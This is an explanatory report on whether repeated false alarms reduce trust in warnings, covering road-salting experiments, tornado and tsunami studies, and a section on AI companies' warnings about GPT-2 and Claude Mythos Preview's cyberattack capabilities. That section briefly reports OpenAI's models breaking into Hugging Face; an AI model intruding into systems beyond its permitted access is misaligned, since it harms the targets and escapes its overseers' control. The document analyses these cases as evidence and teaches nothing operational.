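In an experiment, the researcher decides who gets false alarms, which avoids the problem that areas with many false alarms differ from other areas in other ways. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of a series of winter nights. The experiment first appeared in LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which gives the details.

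Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Each night a computer aid told students whether to salt. It recommended salting when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of the groups also saw that chance. Students who did well won a few real dollars.

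The table covers the 60 nights. The trust scores, on a scale from one to six, are for students who saw only the advice. The last two columns give the average expected cost of the students' decisions, so lower is better.

| Threshold for advice | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Trust | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 of 18 | 2.29 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
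| 20% | 64% | 2 of 18 | 2.42 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 of 18 | 2.69 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 of 18 | 2.57 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who got the most false alarms trusted the advice least and made the worst decisions, doing no better than a control group that saw only the forecast temperature. But reducing false alarms helped only up to a point. At the 40% threshold, the aid missed most freezing nights, and students followed its advice less than at 20% or 30%.

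LeClerc and Joslyn called this the first evidence they knew of for a significant cry-wolf effect on weather decisions in a controlled experiment, though the effect was only moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Part of the effect may have been good sense, because with a threshold of 10%, the aid sometimes recommended salting when it wasn't worth the money, and students were right to ignore that advice.

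Giving students the probability worked better than reducing false alarms. For students with the 20% threshold, it lowered the cost by $59 a night and made them more likely to follow the advice. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% lowered the cost by only $17, which could be chance. People who see a probability know in advance that many warnings will be false, so they have less reason to stop trusting the warnings after a night without frost.

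Giving people a probability can make them less likely to act when the danger is unlikely but still worth guarding against. In earlier versions of the task, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the figure salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. A resident who reads that a megaquake has a 1% chance of following within the week may likewise fail to take worthwhile precautions.

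Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) compared the effects of false alarms and missed events in an online experiment, described in Nautilus. Participants received forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection against extreme weather. People who often got false alarms spent less on protection than people with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not they had a warning, because they stopped believing forecasts of a safe season.

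Experiments like these show that false alarms can make people respond less, which surveys alone cannot show. They are less useful for predicting how much false alarms would reduce the response to a real warning service. A student who ignores the advice risks a few dollars and learns each time whether the advice was right. Someone at home during a tornado warning risks their life, can look out of the window or call a neighbour, and may never find out whether there was a tornado ten miles away.

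### Eight false sirens in Carnation

Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington state, had a long series of false alarms when there was no real danger. A dam 16 miles upstream could send a 30-foot wave through the town if it failed. In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system set it off by accident. Sirens sounded for more than 40 minutes, and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. People evacuated at once, and traffic on the road out of town was soon at a standstill.

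Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. Collienne Becker, a resident who had expected to die that first day, told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real. The mayor, Jim Ribail, drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found nobody else was coming. But the director of the town's senior centre said the alarms had left it better prepared, with a clearer understanding of how to evacuate.

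These are accounts from a few people, and no one surveyed the town before and after. But they fit the experiments, and conditions in Carnation were close to the worst possible for trust in the sirens. Every alarm was false, another sounded even after a new system replaced the old one in 2023, and no real flood came to restore the sirens' credibility. Suppose the chance of a dam failure is one in 10,000 each year, and the siren sounds falsely twice a year. Only about one alarm in 20,000 would be real. Becker would be right to think the next one was probably false, but driving to higher ground is a minor inconvenience compared with drowning, and waiting to check could use up most of the hour she had to get out.

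A single mistaken alarm may affect people in different ways. In January 2018, people in Hawaii received a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile, and the authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction. In a later survey, at least one man said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

### Why the studies disagree

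Researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Some used the official false alarm ratio, while others used people's beliefs about it. The outcomes they studied ranged from deaths to answers to questions about an imagined storm.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Outcome | Result with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
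| Trainor and colleagues | Official ratio | Action reported within weeks | Less action |
| Lim and colleagues | Official ratio | Action recalled later | No clear change |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Action recalled later | Slightly more action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived errors | Response to an imagined warning | Less action, through lower trust |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Evacuation from floods | Less evacuation |
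| LeClerc and Joslyn | Ratio set by the researchers | Decisions in a game | Less trust and worse decisions, up to a point |

Delay could explain why casualties rise even where surveys find little change in behaviour. Someone who spends five minutes checking a tornado warning before going to the basement would count as having acted in either American survey, but a tornado that arrives in four minutes could kill them. According to Lim and colleagues, Paul and colleagues found after the Joplin tornado that people in an area with frequent false alarms were slow to respond.

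Studies of how common people believe false alarms are and studies that use official figures can both be right. People who think most warnings are false may ignore them, as in Kyushu. But if those beliefs come mainly from trust in the forecasters, rumours or one bad experience, a lower official false alarm ratio may not change them. In Trainor and colleagues' full analysis, trust in local weather providers was linked to how common people thought false alarms were, but the county's official ratio was not.

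Differences between places may explain much of the remaining link between false alarms and casualties. Areas with many false alarms may also have more mobile homes, weak buildings and tornadoes at night, all of which could raise casualties. Simmons and Sutter allowed for several such factors, but no study that compares areas can allow for every difference between them. A better test would follow the same people for several years and record each warning, whether they thought it was justified, and how quickly they responded to the next one.

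### How large is the effect?

The evidence supports a small to moderate effect of false alarms on how people respond to ordinary tornado warnings. If a county's false alarm ratio rose by ten percentage points, the share of people who shelter might stay the same, based on Lim and colleagues' results, or fall by about a sixth, based on Trainor and colleagues' model. The true drop is probably closer to zero than to a sixth, because the larger estimate depends on only 17 places. But even a small drop matters in a violent tornado, and neither survey measured how long people delayed before sheltering.

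A much larger rise in false alarms could do more damage. In the invented season of 1,000 storms, moving from the strict to the loose threshold raised the false alarm ratio by 30 percentage points. The loose threshold no longer protected more people than the strict one if the response fell by about a quarter. Trainor and colleagues' model would predict that sheltering falls by about half, while Lim and colleagues' results suggest it would hardly fall at all. Few real services have made such a large change, so both estimates extrapolate well beyond the ordinary differences between counties in the data.

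The studies also lead to different advice for forecasters. Lim and colleagues recommend that forecasters who can't decide whether to issue a warning should issue it. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. In 2017, when forecasters were missing more tornadoes and giving less notice, Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that he still saw merit in reducing false alarms (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*). Better radar or forecasts could reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes.

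The effect is likely to be stronger when false alarms come repeatedly from the same source, have no visible cause and are never followed by the event they warn of. All of this was true in Carnation. Most tornado warnings don't meet all these conditions, because even when no tornado forms, there is usually a dark sky, wind or hail, and eventually a tornado does hit somewhere nearby.

Warning services could make more use of this difference by explaining false alarms afterwards. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service has no system for telling people that a warning was a false alarm, or why. A short message could explain, for example, that the storm was rotating strongly but weakened before it reached the town. People who would otherwise assume a mistake could then see that the warning was justified. None of these studies tested such messages, but sending them would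 cost little and would not cause forecasters to miss more tornadoes.

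## Have AI warnings lost credibility through false alarms?

Critics of AI companies cite two warnings in particular as false alarms: OpenAI's about GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Neither was a clear false alarm. OpenAI's was much milder than its reputation suggests, and outside tests have supported a large part of Anthropic's. Some software experts trust Anthropic less because of its warning, but researchers have hardly studied whether the public does too.

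### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for a page or more. The company released a much smaller version and withheld the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It accepted that other researchers could build a similar model, and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion.

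The next day, The Independent published a stronger version of OpenAI's statement under the headline *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). OpenAI had listed things people might do with such a model, without saying how likely they were or when they might happen, and had not used the words "too dangerous".

OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then, a survey by its partners at Cornell University had found the full model's text only slightly more convincing than the half-size August version's (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72). Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

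Nobody outside OpenAI could have misused the full model during the nine months the company withheld it, so we can learn little from that period about whether the caution was necessary. The August version is better evidence, since it was almost as convincing and the public had it for over two months without obvious harm. OpenAI may well have overestimated the danger of this model, but the precaution had few downsides, and in August OpenAI had said that it expected the problems of large models to "grow, rather than diminish, over time".

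People remember the episode as a false alarm anyway. Seven years later, when the AI critic Gary Marcus discussed Anthropic's warning in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, a reader asked whether anyone remembered OpenAI saying something similar about GPT-2.

### The case against the Mythos warning

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected companies and software developers, so that they could repair their software before similar models became widely available. It called this programme Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one comparison, Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181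 times, while Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

The team also reported thousands of other serious flaws but withheld the details because more than 99% of what it had found was still unrepaired. It acknowledged that this made some of its claims "difficult to verify".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. False positives, reported flaws that turn out not to be real, matter because people have to check every report. A tool that finds ten real flaws among 1,000 reports may take up more of their time than it saves. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf says that withholding the model helped Anthropic's image as a safety-minded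 company, but that doing so "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims".

Carlini and colleagues found no false positives in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, because an automatic tool can confirm the kind of flaw they were looking for. Security contractors also checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. But neither figure was an overall false-positive rate, and outsiders could not check the reports themselves.

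Other critics went further. The security blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on flyingpenguin, made the comparison with the fable explicit and complained that Anthropic's 244-page safety document on Mythos didn't say how many unknown flaws the model had found. (The claim of thousands was in the separate post by Carlini and colleagues.) The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers pointed out that he couldn't know that without the data he was criticising Anthropic for withholding.

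Daniel Stenberg had more direct evidence. He leads development of curl, a data-transfer program built into billions of devices, and Mythos had found just one vulnerability in it. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", since earlier AI tools had led to more fixes. He added that those tools had more easy bugs to find because they were used first.

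### How well the warning held up

Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic published the kind of figure Khlaaf had asked for. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Human reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were of high or critical severity. The false alarm ratio was therefore about 9% if any real flaw counts as a hit, and 38% if only a serious one does.

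flyingpenguin (2026) objected that the 90.6% applied only to the findings people had checked, and that Anthropic had withheld the material others would need to repeat the calculation. The first point matters because Carlini and colleagues had described sending the most severe findings to human reviewers first. The remaining findings could be better or worse. Khlaaf therefore got a partial answer, but still no comparison with conventional security tools.

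The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell, also found an advance. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. Mythos was also the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The testers estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so they could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

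The most useful outside assessment, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about 15 sets of hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Some outsiders had seen little difference between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they were looking at tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

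The evidence on finding flaws was less clear than the evidence on exploiting them. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Stenberg and Schneier therefore had reason to doubt that the model was much better at finding flaws. However, the charge that the whole warning was marketing does not fit the results on exploiting flaws.

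### Forty-five alarms at curl

The false alarm ratio for a batch of reports sent to curl's developers in November 2026 depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. The developers had signed up for an Anthropic service that scans important open-source programs, and it sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes what the team decided after checking them all.

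| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug, but no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The false alarm ratio was 89% if only vulnerabilities count as hits, but 9% if anything worth repairing counts. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but far too often described bugs as vulnerabilities. The team had also recently raised its standard for a vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

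All five confirmed vulnerabilities were of low severity, and Stenberg wrote that the team might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. Withdrawing would be a small cry-wolf effect among experts, but also a reasonable decision, because each report takes up volunteers' time. But these were warnings about individual flaws, and a high share of trivial ones doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about what its models can do.

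### Two replies to the cry-wolf charge

Another, broader charge is that people have warned about one AI model after another and none has caused a catastrophe. The journalist Kevin Roose has said that people are starting to discount such predictions for this reason.

Before the Mythos warning, the writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse asked on Twitter for specific forecasts of AI disaster that had since proved wrong, and received none that met her standard. She argues that critics often misread calls for regulation as predictions of disaster. Someone who wants developers to test every model above a certain size thinks one of them might be dangerous, not that all of them will be. She also defends OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, because the company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse and delayed the release while it studied them.

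She acknowledges that her search was informal. Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and her followers mostly share her views. She did find mistakes that made the charge more believable, such as proposals for strict rules on models that were already in wide use without apparent harm. She also accepts that the charge would be fair if ten years passed without AI capable of disempowering humanity. The larger weakness of her defence is that few predictions have proved false partly because few of the people warning about AI have been specific enough to be proved wrong, by naming a date and an event.

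The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten) that we should expect several early warnings of a growing danger to prove wrong before one comes true. He imagines a patient who keeps raising the dose of an untested drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each time the patient is fine. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The earlier warnings were reasonable because some dose was bound to be dangerous and nobody knew which.

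How much trust a warner should lose depends on how likely they said the danger was. Suppose a listener starts out equally inclined to believe two people. One says that every new AI model has a probability p of causing a disaster, and the other says the risk is zero. After n models without a disaster, the listener's confidence in the first person should be

confidence = (1 − p)ⁿ ÷ ((1 − p)ⁿ + 1)

| Stated risk per model | After 1 safe model | After 3 | After 10 |
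|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 20% | 44% | 34% | 10% |
| 98% | 2% | under 0.001% | practically zero |

Someone who warned of a 2% risk of disaster loses hardly any credibility when three models turn out to be safe, but someone who was almost certain of disaster should lose nearly all of it after one.

Alexander limits this defence. His invented character Penny Panic predicts before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. The danger she warns of doesn't grow with each election, as a drug's does with each dose, so she can't claim that her failed predictions were just early. Alexander thinks AI is like the drug, because it would be surprising if AI systems never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists.

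His argument gives a convincing reason not to dismiss the next warning just because the last one failed, but it is less help in deciding whether to believe the next one. Many people who warn about AI give no probability, so listeners can't tell which row of the table applies. The risk from each new model could also fall for a time if safeguards improved faster than the models' abilities.

### Why AI warnings are harder to judge than weather warnings

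When an AI developer warns about its own model, it also tells customers and investors how powerful the model is. The National Weather Service has no such commercial interest in its tornado warnings. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that people should read everything a developer publishes with a new model as advertising that may be true but deserves scepticism. But Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) notes that executives who talk about disaster may simply be honest, and that the talk could backfire by leading voters to demand regulation.

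A warning from someone with a conflict of interest is weaker evidence, though it may still be true. Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, and a developer warns about 90% of the dangerous ones but also about 45% of the harmless ones, because warnings attract attention. A model with a warning then has a 33% chance of being dangerous. If the warning came instead from an independent tester who warned about 90% of the dangerous models but only 10% of the harmless ones, the chance would be 69%. The AI Security Institute's results were valuable for this reason, even though they covered less than Anthropic's own.

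It is also unclear what event would prove an AI warning right, whereas people can usually agree on whether a tornado occurred. Carlini and colleagues warned that the period before defenders gained the advantage "may be tumultuous", and people could argue for years about whether it was. Some sceptics treated the release of GPT-5.5 without a catastrophe as evidence against the Mythos warning. Others could say that the attacks had not started yet, or that nobody had noticed them.

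The third difficulty is that a warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of the millennium bug. Many older computer systems stored years as two digits, so programmers feared failures when 1999 became 2000. They had worked on the problem for over a decade before most of the public heard of it. When little went wrong, many people concluded that the fear had been foolish.

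Investigators could try to tell a successful warning from a false alarm by checking whether organisations that ignored the warning suffered more attacks than similar ones that acted on it. They could also study whether attackers could have used the flaws that were repaired, such as the 271 vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in Firefox while testing Mythos. This would show whether the danger was real, but not how often criminals would have found the same flaws without Mythos.

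### Has the public stopped believing the warnings?

No published study appears to have measured whether failed AI warnings make people less likely to respond to the next one. The closest evidence comes from Engagious, a communications firm that tested messages in favour of AI regulation on groups of American conservatives and liberals. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these sessions. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

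In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the break-in, and many were horrified. Future disasters then seemed much more plausible to them. This suggests that a real incident can persuade people who doubt a company's warnings. But Engagious reported no sample size or control group, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. The conservatives may also have distrusted the executives for reasons unrelated to false alarms.

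Other studies did not test whether false alarms have made AI warnings less credible. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and human extinction had the least. People may find extinction hard to imagine, or not see what they could do about it, even if they don't think earlier warnings were false. Experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, which Huber describes, found that apocalyptic warnings about AI did not distract people from its present harms. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard on the danger. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment after the talk was 70%, which is little evidence about the views of the wider public or about trust in those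 who warn.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that by September 2026 people outside the industry increasingly heard the warnings as a safety alarm, and that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with a general collapse in credibility, though the account of how people heard the warnings is a journalist's impression, not a measurement.

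The cry-wolf effect for AI is therefore largely unmeasured. Researchers could adapt the road-salting experiment for security teams. They would give each team warnings with a different false alarm ratio and record how quickly it repaired its systems. To study the public, they could remind randomly chosen people of past warnings that came to nothing, then show them and a control group the same new warning and compare how much each group believed it.

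### How to make an AI warning checkable

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if AI warnings specified an event, a time period, a probability and an outside judge. To give an invented example, a warner could replace the claim that AI will soon make cyberattacks much worse with "There is a 30% chance that, by 30 June 2027, criminals will use an AI-built attack to close a hospital's emergency department for at least 24 hours." The warner would also name an independent body to decide whether it had happened.

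If no hospital closed, the warning would not have been wrong, because the warner had put the chance of that at 70%. Only a series of warnings can show whether someone's probabilities are reliable. One common method gives each forecast a penalty:

penalty = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 30% warning gets a penalty of 0.09 if no hospital closes and 0.49 if one does, while a 95% warning gets 0.90 or 0.0025 in the same two cases. People who exaggerate or play down real dangers would build up large penalties over time.

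A forecast could still look wrong because people acted on the warning and prevented the harm. A warner could deal with this by making the forecast conditional, for instance on fewer than half of hospitals having installed a certain update. The warner could also predict what the model can do instead of the harm it will cause. For example, Anthropic could have predicted that outside testers would get Mythos to build working attacks for at least half of a chosen set of flaws. The testers could have checked this within weeks, without anyone suffering an attack.

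Secrecy is a harder problem, since the details that would prove a claim could also help attackers. Carlini and colleagues partly solved this with cryptography. For some of the flaws they could not describe, they published a hash, a short code calculated from a document. Any change to the document changes the code, and nobody can work out the text from the code. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. Readers can then recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic already had the document in April. But a hash can't prove that the flaw is serious, and Anthropic chose which flaws to include, so the method gives no false alarm ratio.

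To check whether an AI company's warning is a false alarm, someone outside the company has to see a fair sample of the evidence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)* proposed a neutral board that would decide who gets early access to a new model. Auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Such a board could draw a random sample from all 23,019 Mythos findings, have experts check it in private, and publish only the share that were real and the share that were serious. This would give Khlaaf the false-positive rate she wanted without revealing to attackers where the flaws were.

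## How much lead time do people need?

Even people who believe a warning need time to act on it. Ten to fifteen minutes' notice of a tornado is usually enough for a family with a basement, and researchers have not shown that longer notice saves more lives. A coastal town may need hours of notice if thousands of residents leave by the same road.

### A time budget

The notice a household needs is the sum of four times:

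lead time needed = receiving the warning + checking it + preparing + completing the protective action

The table applies this to three households. The tornado household gets 13 minutes' notice, which is the National Weather Service's goal. The nearby tsunami, taken from the earlier calculation, reaches land 23 minutes after the earthquake, and the warning comes five minutes after the earthquake. The household facing the distant tsunami gets as much notice as Hawaii had in July 2025. The other figures are invented. Both tsunami households walk one kilometre to high ground.

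| Minutes | Tornado | Nearby tsunami | Distant tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 13 | 18 | 274 |
| Receiving the warning | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Checking it | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Preparing | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Reaching safety | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Time left over | 4 | −5 | 200 |

The tornado household needs nine minutes, which is close to what people estimate for themselves. For *A Social Perspective of Warn on Forecast*, Hoekstra, Butterworth and colleagues ran a pilot survey asking 136 visitors to the National Weather Center in Norman, Oklahoma, how much notice they would need. On average, they said just under nine minutes to reach shelter, or about 14 if they collected belongings first. Some visitors probably misread the questions, since 17% gave a longer time for sheltering alone than for collecting belongings first. If the estimates are about right, the recent US average warning time of seven or eight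 minutes is slightly too short.

Most of the lead time can pass before people receive the warning. Black and Ashley cite a review from 2000, before smartphones, which found that automatic phone calls and special alert radios could reach about 90% of people within ten minutes. Sirens reached 40% in that time, and the media 10%.

The household near the tsunami's source runs out of time unless it skips the checking and most of the preparation. It would do better not to wait for the official warning. If it left two minutes after the earthquake began, it would reach high ground with seven minutes to spare.

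### Do longer warnings save more lives?

*Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2008) compared casualties with lead times for more than 18,000 US tornadoes from 1986 to 2002, about 300 of which killed someone. Warnings reduced expected injuries by about 32% on average and by over 40% at some lead times. Deaths also fell as lead time increased to about 15 minutes. But tornadoes with longer lead times killed more people than tornadoes with no warning.

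That last result depends on five tornadoes, so Simmons and Sutter did not consider it robust. Simmons explained the result to Live Science in *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*. The largest tornadoes almost always get long lead times because they are the easiest to detect and stay on the ground longest. They are also likely to kill people in ordinary houses, whether those people had two minutes' notice or an hour. Brotzge (2013) found a similar pattern. Supercells caused 97% of tornado deaths in the years studied, and forecasters detected their tornadoes more often and warned of them earlier than other tornadoes.

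Another possible explanation is that when no tornado comes within a quarter of an hour, people decide the warning was false and leave their shelter too soon. Or they may use the extra time to drive away. Simmons said that eight of 23 people killed in recent tornadoes in Oklahoma and Missouri had been in cars, but he didn't know whether they had been trying to escape.

Simmons and Sutter had no information on how people died, so they could not test these ideas directly. But if many people were leaving shelter early or driving, injuries should have risen too, and warnings consistently reduced injuries. A few exceptionally deadly storms are therefore the most likely reason for the extra deaths.

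A later paper, *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death* by Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain, found no statistically significant relationship between lead time and the share of tornadoes that killed anyone. It used records from 1986 to 2023 and grouped lead times into five-minute steps. From October 2007 onward, 2.3% of tornadoes with a warning were deadly, compared with 0.8% of those without one. This is because forecasters are more likely to warn of strong tornadoes, which made up 93% of the deadly ones with a warning.

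The same problem could hide a benefit of longer notice, because the comparison did not adjust for tornado strength at each lead time. It also counted a tornado that killed one person the same as one that killed 100, so a warning that cut the deaths from 100 to one would not have changed the result. The analysis is not evidence that long lead times are harmful, but it doesn't rule out that they help.

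Longer notice may also change how seriously people take a warning. An hour's warning has to cover a larger area than a 15-minute warning because the storm can travel farther. McPherson, Thomas and Klockow (2015), in *SSWR Grant Final Report NA12OAR4590118*, tested the effect of a larger warning area on 5,564 people, who played the managers of airports near a storm. They could close an airport and lose revenue, or keep it open and risk losing twice as much. With a larger warning area, people closed the airport nearest the storm less often and the one farthest away more often. The losses were imaginary, but a larger warning area could also make a family close to a real storm less likely to protect itself.

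### What people would do with an hour

People say they want more notice than they get, but not hours. In 2009, when the average lead time for tornado warnings was 13 minutes, Hoekstra, Klockow and colleagues surveyed 320 visitors to the National Weather Center for *A preliminary look at the social perspective of warn-on-forecast*. On average, the visitors wanted 34 minutes. Most said a tornado would feel less life-threatening with an hour's notice.

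The pilot survey also asked what people would do with 15 minutes and with an hour. Some gave more than one answer.

| Planned response | With 15 minutes | With one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Take shelter | 73.5% | 52.9% |
| Get more information | 11% | 43.4% |
| Flee the area | 6.6% | 24.3% |
| Gather or secure belongings | 3.6% | 11.7% |

Someone with an hour can safely spend ten minutes watching the forecast before going to the basement, so part of this change is harmless. The rise in the number who would flee is more worrying, but it may be overstated, since in the full survey the share who would flee rose only slightly. These visitors were also interested enough in weather to tour a forecasting centre, and they were responding to a hypothetical tornado.

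### El Reno, 2013

Thousands of people around Oklahoma City fled on 31 May 2013. A tornado had killed 24 people in the suburb of Moore 11 days earlier, and forecasters had predicted the new storms days ahead. At 5:36 pm they issued a tornado warning for a storm near El Reno, west of the city. A tornado followed 19 minutes later and grew to 4.2 km across, the widest on record.

One broadcaster told people who could not get underground, "you've got to go south and you need to go now". *A Spatiotemporal Perspective on the 31 May 2013 Tornado Evacuation* (Hatzis and Klockow-McClain, 2022) used traffic counts to study the evacuation. Between 6 and 8 pm, the number of vehicles passing one point on Interstate 35 fell from 7,133 an hour to 888. On a normal Friday in May it fell only from 8,509 to 5,593, so the traffic had probably almost stopped. At 14 of the area's 33 counting stations, the main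 flow of traffic abruptly reversed direction. In six metropolitan areas over eight years, no other day had reversals at more than eight stations.

The tornado died out before it reached the city. It killed eight people, all of them in vehicles. Four had been chasing the storm, according to the National Weather Service's *May 2013 Oklahoma Tornadoes and Flash Flooding* (2014). None of the people fleeing the city died in a tornado. But Hatzis and Klockow-McClain cite an estimate that a tornado of that size could have killed about 225 drivers if it had crossed the jammed roads. The estimate assumes that half of the drivers in a 200-metre-wide strip would have died.

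Driving away from a tornado can work if people leave early enough. The city manager of Moore said the death toll on 20 May was kept down by the thousands who left, according to GBH's *No universal best practice to save yourself from tornadoes* (2013). Ross, LaDue and Correia, in *Motivators and Important Factors Influencing Tornado Decisions in Oklahoma During May 2013*, cite a study of a 1999 outbreak, which found that people who drove away early generally reached safety, while those who stayed at home faced a higher risk. Ross and colleagues consider leaving hours before a storm acceptable, but think it is probably too late to leave once people can see the storm or hear the sirens.

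The local forecast office gave similar advice. It discouraged people from fleeing by car, but several hours before the storms it posted guidelines for anyone determined to go, according to UCAR's *A terrible tornado*. A warning is dangerous when it comes somewhere between a few minutes and a few hours ahead, because driving away looks possible but traffic can make it impossible. A 20 km drive takes 20 minutes at 60 km/h, but two hours if traffic slows to 10 km/h.

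The El Reno tornado is weak evidence that longer notice by itself makes people flee. It was rush hour on a Friday, people were still frightened after Moore, and some had started driving before the broadcaster's advice. Traffic in Oklahoma City usually falls after a tornado warning, presumably because people get off the roads. In Ross and colleagues' small survey, nine of 61 people drove out of the area that day, most often because they felt unsafe at home. A nearby shelter might have helped them more than another half-hour of warning.

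### Kamchatka, 2025

After the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 30 July 2025, some coasts had far more notice of the tsunami than others. The nearby port of Severo-Kurilsk flooded, and about 2,000 residents evacuated. There were no serious casualties, according to Gulf News' *Tsunami impact zones revealed* (2025).

Northern Japan had about two hours before the first waves arrived. The earthquake struck at about 8:25 am Japanese time, and the authorities warned of waves up to 3 metres high along the Pacific coast from Hokkaido to Wakayama (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by Prime Minister ISHIBA Shigeru Regarding the Tsunami*, 2025). They told more than two million people to evacuate. The first waves reached Hokkaido at about 10:30 am, and the highest wave, at Kuji, measured 1.3 metres. One woman died when her car went off a cliff as she drove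 to higher ground. In Hokkaido, 10 people were injured while evacuating and 11 others suffered heat exhaustion, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025).

After reaching high ground, these people had to wait there. The warnings stayed in force after the small early waves because later waves can be larger than the first. The authorities downgraded the warnings to advisories that night and lifted the last advisories the next day, ANI reported. People who evacuate in summer may therefore need water and shade for many hours, and time to pack for the wait.

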